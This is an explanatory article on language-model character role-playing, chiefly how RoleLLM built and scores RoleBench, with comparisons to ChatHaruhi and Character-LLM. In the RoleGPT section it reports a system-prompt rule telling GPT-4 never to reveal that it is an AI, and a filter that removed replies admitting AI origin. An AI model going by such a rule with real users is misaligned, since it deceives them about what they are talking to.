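# Character role-playing in language models: RoleLLM and the benchmarks for imitating a character's speech

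## What does it mean for a language model to play a character faithfully?

In character role-playing, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers as a particular figure, such as Sherlock Holmes or Jack Sparrow. A user or company tells the model whom to play, and its replies should read as that figure's. Researchers measure how well this works with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring method. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, RoleBench, a dataset covering 100 characters.

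In one RoleBench item, the task is to give the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. The plain answer is "3". The stored reply for Hannibal Lecter, the cultured cannibal of *The Silence of the Lambs*, begins "Three, my dear", names the fruits and ends "Quite the charming little selection of fruits, isn't it?" Both answers are correct, and Lecter's adds a manner of speaking but very little else. It draws on no event in his life and shows no decision typical of him.

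### Style, knowledge and behaviour

Fidelity to a character can therefore mean at least three things. *Speaking style* is how the character talks. *Knowledge of the character's life* covers the people, events and possessions in the story. *In-character behaviour* is making choices and taking actions that fit the character's personality, values and situation, whatever the wording. A reply can easily have one of these without the others.

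Wang and colleagues asked several models playing Jack Sparrow to name their most prized possession. GPT-4 named the compass and called the questioner "mate", but then said the compass had once belonged to "the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow", the character it was playing. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained named Sparrow's ship, the Black Pearl, in plainer English. Wang and colleagues count the ship as the right answer and the compass as a gap in knowledge. That seems harsh, since the compass is also Sparrow's and GPT-4 correctly described it as pointing to whatever one wants most. GPT-4's clearer failure was to talk about Sparrow as if he were someone else, which a check on pirate vocabulary would miss.

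Wang and colleagues divide a character's knowledge by its source. Script-based knowledge is what the script records, such as Tony Stark building the first Iron Man suit while captive in a cave. Script-agnostic knowledge is what such a person would know anyway, such as Stark's knowledge of business and technology.

Researchers disagree about how a model should reply when a question goes beyond what its character could know. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "character hallucination" for replies that show such knowledge. When its Beethoven is asked to write a sorting routine in Python, he says he does not understand the request, and the paper counts this as good acting. In a sample conversation from *RoleLLM*, by Wang and colleagues, the Monkey King of a sixteenth-century Chinese novel explains how hydrogen peroxide kills bacteria. Wang and colleagues want a correct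 answer in the character's voice, and they removed refusals from their data. Shao and colleagues would mark the same reply down. No reply to such a question can meet both standards, so a model that scores high on one test may well score low on the other.

Behaviour is harder to see in a single reply. Wang Duoyu, the hero of the Chinese comedy *Hello Mr. Billionaire*, has to spend 100 million in a month and keep the task secret. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot of him in *ChatHaruhi* and found that it could not keep the secret well. A reply that reveals the secret may still sound exactly like him. *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey of the field by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a model playing the user's enemy, which plays the part worse the more helpful it is. This is a problem for general-purpose assistants because developers train them to be helpful.

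Chen and colleagues call behaviour in any situation the essence of role-playing. They explain that most research deals with conversation because conversational behaviour is the easiest kind to collect. *RoleLLM* fits that description, as its stated design principles cover speaking style and role-specific knowledge but not behaviour.

### What a speaking style consists of

Speaking style consists of vocabulary, syntax (how the character builds sentences) and tone. In Lecter's reply, the vocabulary includes "my dear", and the syntax includes a sentence without a main verb and a short question added at the end. The tone is courteous, which a reader who knows who is speaking finds slightly alarming.

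Wang and colleagues set two criteria for imitating a style. *Lexical consistency* means that the replies contain the character's usual catchphrases and idioms. *Dialogic fidelity* means that the replies suit the context and resemble the character's example dialogue in style. In their example of a pirate, lexical consistency calls for nautical words like "aweigh" and pet phrases like "matey" and "ahoy", and dialogic fidelity for colloquial phrasing, gruffness, and a tone that suggests adventure and lawlessness.

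Lexical consistency corresponds to vocabulary, while dialogic fidelity covers both syntax and tone. Lexical consistency is much easier to measure, because a simple search can find every "ahoy" in a reply but can't detect a gruff tone. A model could also do well on lexical consistency, but not on dialogic fidelity, by adding "matey" to each sentence of an insurance letter.

Other teams divide role-playing into different components, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues separate a character's knowledge and background, personality, and linguistic habits, the last of which they regard as the easiest for a model to mimic. Shao and colleagues include speaking style under "personality", along with emotions and reactions, so their personality score partly measures voice.

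### Characters and general personas

Character-level role-playing is narrower than role-playing in general. Many systems give a model a professional role as its persona, mostly to improve its performance on a task. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes software projects in which models act as chief technology officer, engineer and tester, and medical systems in which they act as doctors. The paper also distinguishes role-playing from personalization, in which the model adapts its answers to the user's persona.

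Older dialogue research also used thin personas. Chen and colleagues quote one from Persona-Chat, a 2018 dataset of about 10,000 conversations between paid participants. The persona is a few lines such as "I am not a social person." Another dataset, from the Chinese social network Weibo, lists age, gender, city and star sign.

A character like Holmes comes with a plot, relationships and a long record of dialogue, which give a model more to work from but also far more ways to be wrong. A model playing "a programmer" can say almost anything a competent programmer might say, but most of what a competent detective might say would be wrong for Holmes.

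### How a model takes on a character

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word fragment is likely to come next. The estimate depends on the input text and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A developer who wants the model to play a character can change either the input or the weights.

The simplest method is a *system instruction*, text at the start of the conversation that tells the model how to behave. In 2023 users shared a template that told a chatbot to act like a given character, using "the tone, manner and vocabulary" of that character, and to know everything the character knows. Li and colleagues found that this template depends on what the model has already learned about the film or book, does little to stop the model from making things up, and lets the model's own way of talking show through. They also noticed that chat models avoid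 repeating lines from their instructions, which they attribute to earlier training with human feedback. In their revised template, they therefore tell the model that it is cosplaying and should reuse the original lines.

*Few-shot prompting* adds examples to the instruction: a handful of exchanges in the character's voice for the model to continue. ChatHaruhi, the system that Li and colleagues built, picks these examples afresh for each question, by searching the script for the scenes closest to it in meaning. Their formula for a reply puts the pieces together:

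$$a = \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} P(a' \mid s_R, D(q,R), q, H, \Theta)$$

Here $a$ is the most probable reply to the question $q$, $s_R$ is the system instruction for the character $R$, $D(q,R)$ is the set of retrieved scenes, $H$ is the conversation so far, and $\Theta$ is the model's weights. Prompting changes the inputs but not $\Theta$, and it uses part of the context window in every exchange. With GPT-3.5, ChatHaruhi allowed up to 1,500 tokens for scenes and 1,200 for the conversation, enough for about six to ten rounds.

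*Fine-tuning* changes the weights $\Theta$. The developer trains an existing model further on pairs of instructions and desired replies, which makes those replies more probable. For role-playing, the replies are in the character's voice, and another language model has usually written them. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so Wang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices whose products are added to them. The fine-tuned model can then play the character from a short instruction, because much of the character's voice and knowledge is in the weights.

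Scoring methods fall into two families, and RoleBench uses both. One compares the reply with a reference answer, a stored reply that counts as good. Li and colleagues proposed giving the chatbot the cue for one of the character's scripted lines and computing how close its reply is in meaning to that line. In the other family, a person or a language model rates the reply or picks the better of two. Shao and colleagues put interview questions to their own trained models and to ordinary chat models playing the same figures, and GPT-3.5 scored the answers out of seven for memorization, values, personality, hallucination and stability. A reference answer is only one of many good replies, so the comparison can give a low score to an equally good reply that is worded differently. A judge has to know the character, which Shao and colleagues give as a reason human evaluation is difficult here.

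### From Character.AI to RoleLLM

Role-playing with chatbots became popular before researchers had a way to score it. Two former Google employees founded the chatbot service Character.AI in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Its users describe characters, many from films, games and books, and publish them for others to talk to.

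The uses of role-playing models have since spread. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and companionship, and cites a May 2025 figure of over 25 million monthly users for Character.AI alone. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a newer count of roughly 21 million accounts in the United States, over 2 million of them belonging to minors. The first figure counts active users and the second counts accounts, so together they do not show a decline.

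Despite its audience, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month and facing lawsuits over harm to young users. The company announced a buyer for the platform, at over 32 million dollars, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney, which owns Jack Sparrow, is to pay 20 million dollars for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A Delaware court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

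ChatHaruhi came first among the research projects, in August 2023. The volunteers who built it named it after the anime heroine Haruhi Suzumiya and released 54,726 dialogues for 32 characters. Of these, 22,752 came from scripts, novels and similar sources, and language models generated the rest. The abstract reports that automatic and human evaluations showed an improvement, but the body of the paper describes both the quantitative experiments and the user study as still in progress. Its evidence is a side-by-side set of sample replies for three characters.

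*Character-LLM* and *RoleLLM* both appeared that October. For *Character-LLM*, Shao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn Wikipedia pages on nine figures, including Socrates, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, into about 1,600 scenes each, with dialogue and inner thoughts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on each figure's scenes. They added fewer than 100 scenes per figure to train each model to profess ignorance of things like Python. In the interviews, the trained models beat two other models of the same size on most measures and came close to ChatGPT, but they did poorly at reflecting the character's values.

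Those results should be treated with some caution, because GPT-3.5 both wrote the training scenes and marked the answers. For example, Shao and colleagues showcase a reply from their Beethoven and praise him for recalling his father's harshness with feeling, as a person would. In the same reply, he says that his mother worked as a seamstress to support him in his early days in Vienna. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

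Wang and colleagues cited three shortcomings in earlier work as the reason for *RoleLLM*. Most of that work dealt with general personas and neglected individual characters. Open data and benchmarks were scarce. The models that played characters best, such as GPT-4, were closed, so developers paid for each use, could not fine-tune them, and had to fit everything about the character into the prompt. Character.AI did not offer a programming interface, so the team typed 500 test questions into its website by hand.

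The complaint about data was a little overstated, because ChatHaruhi's dialogues had been public for some weeks. The complaint about benchmarks was fair, because ChatHaruhi had no finished measurements. To address the cost, Wang and colleagues proposed paying once for GPT-4 to generate a large set of in-character replies, then training small open models on them.

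## How does RoleLLM turn scripts into examples of a character's speech?

Wang and colleagues used film and television scripts to choose 100 characters and collect samples of how they talk. GPT-4 then wrote replies for those characters. Sherlock Holmes is a good example of the process because the paper prints part of his profile.

### Choosing the characters

The team gathered 916 English scripts, 661 from a public collection of screenplays and 255 from SummScreen, a dataset of television transcripts. They also manually added 24 Chinese scripts and picked five characters from them, including Sun Wukong, the Monkey King.

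RoleLLM gave GPT-4 only the titles of the English scripts and asked it to name the main characters, grade how distinct each one's speaking style is, from "not distinct" to "extremely distinct", and give a reason. Under the prompt's criteria, the grade depends on whether people could tell who is speaking from the words alone, and a catchphrase or a strange way of speaking counts as a bonus.

The researchers checked the characters with the top two grades and added some similar ones by hand, for a total of 107. They then had GPT-4 rate all 107 with almost the same prompt as before, and it rated every one highly. This is weak confirmation, since GPT-4 had already picked many of them for the same reason. Finally, the researchers removed characters with fewer than 25 turns of dialogue, which left 95 English and 5 Chinese characters.

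This procedure favours characters with distinctive voices. The list includes Shrek, Jack Sparrow, the Dude and HAL 9000, any of whom most filmgoers could recognise from a line or two. It excludes plain speakers, who make up most of the characters in most scripts. That is sensible for a dataset about speaking style, because nobody can judge an imitation of a voice with no distinctive features. But it leaves RoleBench with little to offer on characters who reveal themselves mainly through their decisions.

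The procedure also favours famous characters. GPT-4 saw no scripts at this stage, so it could name and grade only characters covered in its training data. The team reinforced this by asking GPT-4 basic questions about each character and having annotators confirm that it had good knowledge of the character, because GPT-4 would later write the profiles.

### The profile of Sherlock Holmes

A character profile in RoleLLM consists of a description, any catchphrases, and dialogue from the script. GPT-4 wrote the description and catchphrases, and the researchers checked them.

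RoleLLM uses one prompt to get a description of the character, in a sentence or a paragraph, that covers personality, life experience, main storyline and important events. It uses a second prompt to change "the character" to "you", so that the text can be used directly in a system instruction. Holmes is described as a "brilliant and eccentric consulting detective" who struggles with social interactions, works with Dr. Watson and faces Moriarty. For his catchphrase, GPT-4 gave "Elementary, my dear Watson", which Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote in that form.

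In the description, Holmes also grows more empathetic "throughout the series", although the dialogue in his profile comes from a single film script. GPT-4 seems to have blended several versions of Holmes, so the profile combines a life story drawn from many versions with lines from only one. The researchers kept the description. Most users would probably not mind, because the popular idea of Holmes is also a blend.

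For the dialogue, a program split each script into turns and labelled each with its act, place in the script and speaker. Narration counts as a turn because it supplies the setting. The program then grouped the turns into rounds, each ending with a line from the character being imitated. In one of Holmes's rounds, the narrator describes him overpowering a thug, hitting the man twice with his own gun and taking a cigar from his pocket. Then Holmes says, "Hhhmm, good cigar. Who do you work for?"

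That line is funny and in character, but only to a reader who knows what has just happened. It also contains no catchphrase or display of deduction. A model that learned from the description alone would produce a wordier Holmes who more often says he is clever.

The program makes some parsing errors. In this scene, it left the thug's line, "What's goin' on, John?", inside the narration. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are noisy and sparse, though RoleBench's statistics list 140,726 rounds, or about 1,400 per character.

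### RoleGPT: how GPT-4 gets into character

RoleGPT is GPT-4 with a two-part prompt. The first part is a system instruction containing the character's name, description and catchphrases, followed by rules that are the same for every character. GPT-4 must show the character's personality, imitate their speaking style fully and never reveal that it is an AI. It must also avoid being verbose "or too formal or polite". The rule against formality and politeness suits Jack Sparrow better than Hannibal Lecter or Queen Elizabeth I, who are both among the 100 characters.

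The second part is five exchanges from the character's profile, chosen anew for each question. RoleGPT selects them with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents against a query. Here, each exchange is a document and the user's question is the query.

Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994), in *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*, explain the formula as a combination of three kinds of evidence. A word that occurs in few documents tells more than one that occurs in many. A word that occurs often in a document tells more about that document, though doubling the count does not double the weight. And an occurrence in a short document counts for more than one in a long document. For word $i$ and exchange $j$, the weight is

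$$w_{ij} = \log\frac{N}{n_i} \cdot \frac{f_{ij}\,(k_1+1)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_j}{\bar{L}}\right)+f_{ij}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of exchanges in the profile, $n_i$ is the number that contain the word, and $f_{ij}$ is how often the word occurs in the exchange being scored. $L_j$ is the length of that exchange and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. An exchange's score is the sum of the weights of the question's words that occur in it, and RoleGPT takes the five exchanges with the highest scores.

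The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control the effects of repetition and length, respectively. Robertson and Spärck Jones suggest setting $k_1$ to 2 and $b$ to 0.75, and *Okapi BM25*, a page from a 2008 textbook, gives 1.2 to 2 as a reasonable range for $k_1$. With $k_1$ at 2 and an exchange of average length, a word that occurs once gets its rarity weight, $\log(N/n_i)$. A word that occurs twice gets 1.5 times that weight, and a word never gets more than three times its rarity weight, however often it occurs.

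Suppose Holmes's profile holds 1,000 exchanges, with "Watson" in 300 of them and "cigar" in 5. Using natural logarithms, the rarity weights are about 1.2 for "Watson" and 5.3 for "cigar". A question that mentions both words will therefore retrieve the exchanges containing "cigar" first.

BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a question about tobacco would miss those scenes. ChatHaruhi's search by meaning would be more likely to find them. The difference matters less for most of RoleGPT's task, which was answering general questions that no script covers. If the user asks for the boiling point of water, the best BM25 can find in a Victorian detective film is a scene containing the word "water". The retrieved lines can still show GPT-4 how Holmes talks, but GPT-4 has to make up how he would answer a science question.

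### Examples as chat turns

Wang and colleagues compared three prompt layouts. In the simplest, GPT-4 receives the system instruction and the question, with no examples. The second puts all the examples in a single user message before the question, with a note that they show how the character talks. The third, which they call *dialogue engineering*, presents each cue from the script as a user message and each of the character's lines as the model's own earlier reply.

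Dialogue engineering gives GPT-4 a prompt that looks like a conversation in which it has already answered five times as Holmes. The most likely continuation is a sixth answer in the same voice. Wang and colleagues argue that chat models need this layout because their developers gave up some of the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt to make them better at using the conversation so far.

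A language model then ranked the three replies to each question. The first version of the paper used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the 2024 version used GPT-4.

| Prompt layout | Ranked first by GPT-3.5 | Ranked first by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 9.85% | 9.3% |
| Examples in a single message | 30.19% | 29.8% |
| Examples as chat turns | 61.79% | 63.3% |

Each column adds up to a little over 100%, presumably because the judge sometimes put two layouts in joint first place.

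The two judges agree closely and the gaps are large, so the chat layout probably does produce a stronger imitation of the character's style. It is less clear whether the imitation is more faithful, because under the judge's instructions a more distinctive style is better. The comparison also used only the five Chinese characters and questions about their lives, while RoleGPT was mainly used to answer general questions in English. The layouts also differ in content as well as format, since only the single-message prompt includes an instruction to "switch topics" while keeping the style.

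For the general questions, the team sampled 1,500 short English instructions and 1,479 short Chinese ones from public datasets for training assistants. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers, naming five French writers and putting a comma in the right place. GPT-4 answered each instruction six times as every character who speaks that language, producing about 900,000 replies. The six replies differ because the model picks each word fragment partly at random. Five became candidate reference answers. The sixth is included in the public copy of the data, rolellm's *RoleBench*, so that others can compare their models with RoleGPT.

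All five reference answers for Holmes are therefore GPT-4's imitations of him, and the screenwriters' work influenced them only through the few lines in the prompt.

### Context-Instruct: questions about the character's life

A model could learn to do general tasks, such as sorting numbers, in Sherlock Holmes's voice without learning anything about Moriarty. RoleGPT's replies contain some knowledge of the character, but retrieving that knowledge from a noisy script is unreliable. Wang and colleagues' Context-Instruct method produces it in a denser form, as questions to the character with answers. They used GPT-3.5, which is cheaper than GPT-4, to write these questions and answers.

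RoleLLM first cuts the profile into pieces that fit into GPT-3.5's context window. Each piece of an English script has at least 500 words and four turns of dialogue, and no turn is split between two pieces. RoleLLM cuts off anything beyond 2,000 words. A character can have at most 100 pieces, chosen at random if there are more. RoleLLM ignores the boundaries between acts and episodes because following them would have given too few pieces and so too little variety.

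GPT-3.5 then writes a question, a confidence rating of high or low with a reason for it, and an answer. Wang and colleagues added the rating after early trials without it produced poor questions.

Some questions made sense only to a reader who had the script. In the prompt's example, a question asking Tony Stark why he is angry about Spider-Man's behaviour gets a low "completeness" rating because it does not say which behaviour. Asking Holmes "Why did you take his cigar?" would have the same problem.

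Other questions had false premises. The prompt's example asks Stark what his life was like on Krypton, which is Superman's home planet and does not exist in Stark's world. This question has a low rating for "factualness".

Completeness applies to *script-based* questions, which GPT-3.5 writes with a piece of the script in its prompt, and factualness to *script-agnostic* questions, which it writes without any script. In practice, "script-agnostic" means that GPT-3.5 wrote the question and answer largely from what it learned in training. RoleLLM defines script-agnostic knowledge as general expertise, but the examples in the script-agnostic prompt ask for facts from the films, such as Stark's best friend and his favourite Iron Man suit.

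Even the script-based questions may depend a good deal on the model's memory. The Chinese prompt for them includes an instruction to use the script only as an aid and to rely more on common knowledge of the story and the character. The English prompt has no such instruction.

A more serious limitation is that the rating covers only the question. GPT-3.5 gives it before writing the answer, and both prompts define it as a property of the question. If GPT-3.5 asks Holmes a sensible question about Moriarty and then invents the answer, the rating will still be high, and no later step compares the answer with the script.

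Each piece of script yields three triplets, for an average of about 150 per character. Twenty runs on the character's description yield another 200. If the total is below 400, GPT-3.5 generates more script-agnostic triplets until it reaches 400.

RoleLLM then filtered the triplets twice. It first kept only those with a high rating, which removed 30% of them. It then used BM25 again, this time to find similar questions, and removed about 66% of the remaining triplets. This high share is not surprising after 20 or more runs on the same description. Some of the discarded near-duplicates later became test questions.

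Those percentages would leave about 95 of 400 triplets. But RoleBench has roughly 205 questions about each character's life, and at most 50 of them are recovered test questions. Either GPT-3.5 wrote many more than 400 triplets for the typical character, or the percentages are rough.

Questions with false premises are a good opportunity to show a character correcting the user, as the prompt's own reply to the Krypton question does. Because the first filter drops these questions, the smaller models have few such corrections to learn from.

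Wang and colleagues note that this data has a less distinct speaking style than RoleGPT's, and they attribute this to having fewer example dialogues in the prompt. The wording of the prompts is probably another reason. According to the paper, they include instructions to imitate the speaking style, but the printed prompts contain only instructions for writing questions, ratings and answers. In the prompts' examples, Stark answers questions about himself in a helpful, encyclopaedic tone.

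### What went into RoleBench

Before assembling the dataset, the team removed replies of four kinds:

- replies that break off without a final punctuation mark
- replies that admit to coming from an AI
- replies that begin with the character's name, as in a script
- refusals to answer

The first rule is needed mostly because the settings cut RoleGPT off after 200 tokens. The last rule is harder to apply to a character who is rude by nature. The paper's examples include three replies by Stifler, the lout from *American Pie*, to a question about the boiling point of water. Two of them give 212 degrees Fahrenheit. In the other, which was kept, he swears, says he is not a scientist and gives no answer.

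The version that Wang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in August 2024 gives the same total as the first version, 168,093 samples.

| Part of RoleBench | Source of the replies | Samples | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | RoleGPT (GPT-4) | 140,225 | 1,500 |
| General, Chinese | RoleGPT (GPT-4) | 7,384 | 1,479 |
| Role-specific, English | Context-Instruct (GPT-3.5) | 18,949 | 18,949 |
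| Role-specific, Chinese | Context-Instruct (GPT-3.5) | 1,535 | 1,535 |

The general part has 147,609 samples and the role-specific part has 20,484. A general sample seems to be one character paired with one instruction, with up to five replies. There are 142,500 possible pairings in English, so cleaning removed fewer than 2% of them outright.

About 60% of the general samples are what the paper calls knowledge-intensive questions, and only 15% are open questions. Lecter's fruit question has a fixed answer, but an open question, such as a request for advice, would let Holmes disagree with Watson.

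RoleLLM counts 13,220 of the role-specific samples as script-agnostic and 7,164 as script-based. These add up to 20,384, 100 short of the stated total, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. Either way, GPT-3.5's prompt included a piece of the script for only about 4% of RoleBench. For the rest, the scripts supplied at most a few lines of example dialogue.

### How good are the replies?

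To check the quality, the team gave one expert annotator 100 random samples from the general part and 100 from the role-specific part, to be judged on three increasingly strict criteria. All of the replies addressed the instruction, 84% also reflected the character's speaking style well enough, and 77% were correct as well.

With 200 samples, the last two figures could easily be off by five or six percentage points. They also give the general and role-specific parts equal weight, although the general part is seven times as large, and the paper does not report the two separately. If the role-specific replies are weaker in style, as Wang and colleagues believe, the general ones presumably did better than 84%.

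Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, passed all three questions. Asked to sort five numbers, he complains in one reply that this is work for bookworms, sorts them correctly, and boasts that "no one sorts like Gaston". The boast is a joke based on his song in the film, which is about how nobody does anything like Gaston. GPT-4 applied the song's pattern to a new verb instead of just repeating a catchphrase.

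The replies that failed on style typically had none of the character's style at all. For example, Professor Dorr, the florid Southern conman of *The Ladykillers*, had to turn a passive sentence into an active one and replied only "Fingerprints stained the glass."

Another failed reply imitates Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Asked for three objects made from plastic, he lists a toothbrush, a water bottle and a credit card, then adds that it would be more accurate to name the types of plastic, and names three. The imitation is excellent until he says "Bazinga!", which Sheldon says in the series after playing a joke on someone, because he hasn't played a joke here. The annotator passed the reply on style but failed it on the strictest question. In *RoleLLM*'s terms, the reply has lexical consistency but lacks dialogic fidelity.

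The imitation of Gregory House, the misanthropic doctor of the series *House*, failed at the same point. He says, correctly, that a sentence needs no extra comma, and ends with his motto, "Everybody lies." In between, he addresses the user as "my dear Watson", a phrase that belongs in Sherlock Holmes's profile. The creators of *House* based him on Holmes, which may explain GPT-4's mistake.

The annotator was not always so strict. In another reply, from the role-specific part, Sheldon says he has learned to cope with change by "cultivating an openness to new experiences and perspectives" and by accepting failure as a natural part of learning. The annotator passed this reply on all three questions, although it sounds like a school counsellor and the Sheldon of the series will not let anyone else sit in his spot on the sofa.

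## How does RoleBench score a reply, and what does the score reward?

RoleBench compares a reply with a stored reference answer and also uses an LLM judge to rank it against another model's reply. Both methods depend on what GPT models wrote about the character.

### Overlap in wording

Wang and colleagues measured overlap with Rouge-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) to grade automatic summaries by comparing them with human-written ones.

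Rouge-L looks for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the reference $X$ has $m$ words and the reply $Y$ has $n$ words, then

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m+n}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the reply reproduces. Precision, $P$, is the share of the reply that comes from the reference. $F_1$ combines the two, so a model can't get a high score just by writing a long reply that includes every word in the reference. Lin's general formula has a weight, $\beta$, that sets the relative importance of recall, and $F_1$ is the case where $\beta$ is 1.

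In one example question from the RoleLLM paper, Jack Sparrow has to say whether the weights 10, 9, 8 and 7 kg are in order from heaviest to lightest. RoleGPT's reply, slightly shortened, is "Aye, that be a yes. They be in order, savvy?" Suppose this reply is the reference and three models give the invented replies below.

| Reply | Words shared in order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
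| "Yes, they are in order." | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| "Heaviest first, mate, lightest last. Drink up!" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Aye, that be a no. They be out of order, savvy?" | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The first reply shares four words with the reference ("yes", "they", "in" and "order"), out of five in the reply and ten in the reference. It is correct, but anyone could have said it. The second reply is also correct and sounds much more like a pirate, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. The third reply scores highest, even though its answer is wrong.

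This is an extreme example, because a good reply has little chance of matching a single short reference. More references improve that chance, and Lin compares the text with each one separately and keeps the best score. RoleBench has up to five references for each general question, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the best score or averaged them all.

Lin tested the Rouge measures by comparing them with human ratings of how well an automatic summary covered the content of a human-written one. Content words matter a great deal in a summary, and two good summaries of the same document will share many of them, whereas two good imitations of Jack Sparrow may share very few.

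### CUS, RAW and SPE

RoleBench gets three scores out of Rouge-L by changing the reference answer.

| Score | Type of question | Reference answer | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUS | General | GPT-4's replies in character | Speaking style |
| RAW | General | The plain answer from the source dataset | Accuracy |
| SPE | About the character | GPT-3.5's answer | Knowledge of the character |

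CUS and RAW apply to the same reply, so a model that gains on CUS but loses on RAW may sound more like the character while making more mistakes. This is worth checking, but RAW measures accuracy poorly when the plain answer is short. If the plain answer to the question about weights is "Yes", a reply of "Yes" gets the full score of 1, the flat reply in the first table gets 0.33, and RoleGPT's shortened reply gets 0.18. All three are correct, and the score falls only because the replies get longer, which nearly always happens when a model uses a character's voice.

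Hannibal Lecter's answer about the list of fruits scores even lower. The plain answer is "3" and he says "Three", which Rouge-L treats as a different word, so his RAW score is zero, the same as if he had miscounted.

RAW still detects some real failures, such as a model that chats in character and never does the task. But part of any fall in RAW comes from having a style at all. The results tables in *RoleLLM* also include an average of the three scores, which combines a reward for talking like the character with a penalty for the extra words.

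*Beware of Your Po!* (2025), a study of the safety risks of training models to role-play, reports only two of the three scores, RAW and SPE. It leaves out CUS because each of its models plays only one character. That seems a weak reason, since a model with one character can still get the voice wrong, and CUS is the only score of the three meant to detect this.

### GPT-4's version of the character

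RoleGPT generated all the reference answers for CUS, so the score measures how closely a reply's wording matches GPT-4's imitation of the character, not the screenwriter's lines.

Colonel Hans Landa, the SS officer in the film *Inglourious Basterds*, illustrates the difference. Given the general instruction to name five famous French writers, RoleGPT's Landa says "I love rumors, but I'm afraid", claims to have little interest in literature, and then names five writers. He does this in both of the replies that Wang and colleagues print. Landa does say he loves rumours in the film, but during a conversation about rumours. He also speaks elegant French in the opening scene, and a human writer might well have him enjoy the question. Such a reply would probably score lower on CUS than one that repeated the misplaced catchphrase.

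Even among GPT-4's replies, the ordinary ones tend to score higher. The paper prints four of its replies as Lecter to the question about fruit. Two of them are "Ah, a simple task indeed. There are three items in your given list" and "Ah, the beauty of simplicity. There are three items in your list." These two overlap with an F1 of 0.64, while the livelier reply that begins "Three, my dear" scores only about 0.12 against either of them. If a new model wrote a reply that lively and the references were of the duller kind, the reply would get a low CUS score and so count as a poor imitation of Lecter.

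Three of the four replies begin with "Ah", and so does one of Landa's. A model could raise its CUS score for many characters at once by learning habits like this, which are more typical of GPT-4 than of Lecter or Landa.

The choice of references also gives RoleGPT an advantage. GPT-4 generated six replies to each instruction. Five serve as the references, and the sixth is scored as RoleGPT's reply. RoleGPT's CUS score for English characters, 57.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, therefore measures how closely GPT-4's replies match each other, not how well GPT-4 plays the characters.

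Such a number can still be useful. Lin similarly scored each human summary against the others to estimate how well a person would do on the same scale. Those summaries came from different people, so the result showed how much independent writers agree. RoleGPT's six replies, however, come from one model with one prompt, so its score goes up if GPT-4 misunderstands a character the same way each time.

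The score also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 would have given almost the same reply six times, and its CUS score would have been close to 100 without any improvement in the acting.

A smaller effect lowers RoleGPT's score. The team removed refusals and unfinished replies from the five references but not from the sixth reply, so RoleGPT's entry still contains some. The cleaning removed few samples outright, so the score probably drops only a little.

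A score of 57.6 is a rough guide to what a very good copy of RoleGPT would get. A model that always gave GPT-4's most typical reply could beat GPT-4's own random sixth attempt, so 57.6 is not a strict ceiling. A model that imitated the script brilliantly, but in words GPT-4 would not have chosen, would probably score well below 57.6.

### New questions and new characters

A fair test has to use material the model did not see in training. RoleBench divides its data in two ways, called splits.

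The *instruction generalisation* split tests a model on new questions for characters it saw in training. In English, the model trains on 1,200 of the general instructions and is tested on the other 300, plus up to 50 questions about each character's life.

The *role generalisation* split tests new characters and exists only in English. The model trains on 80 characters and then plays 10 others, and the test uses 500 general samples for each of the 10 and all the questions about their lives. The model must infer how each one talks from the short description and catchphrases in its instructions, plus whatever it learned about the character before the role-play training.

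Both splits are reasonable for the general instructions. The first split's questions about a character's life are more of a problem, because the team drew them from questions it had filtered out of the training data.

Based on the percentages in the previous section, of every 100 questions from GPT-3.5, 30 had low ratings, about 46 were near-duplicates, and about 24 were left for training. If the test questions came from all the removed questions, roughly 60% of the candidates were near-duplicates. For example, the training data might include "Sherlock Holmes, what do you think of Moriarty?" and the test might include "Sherlock Holmes, how would you describe Moriarty?"

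As a precaution, Wang and colleagues used BM25, the word-matching formula from earlier, to choose the 50 least similar questions for each character with more than 50 discarded questions. For the other characters, they kept every discarded question.

RoleLLM also gives a reason for not using an ordinary train/test split. Once the near-duplicates are gone, the remaining questions cover separate facts that can't be inferred from one another. Learning who Watson is, for example, doesn't teach a model what Moriarty did. Holding some facts out of training would therefore have tested only what the model already knew.

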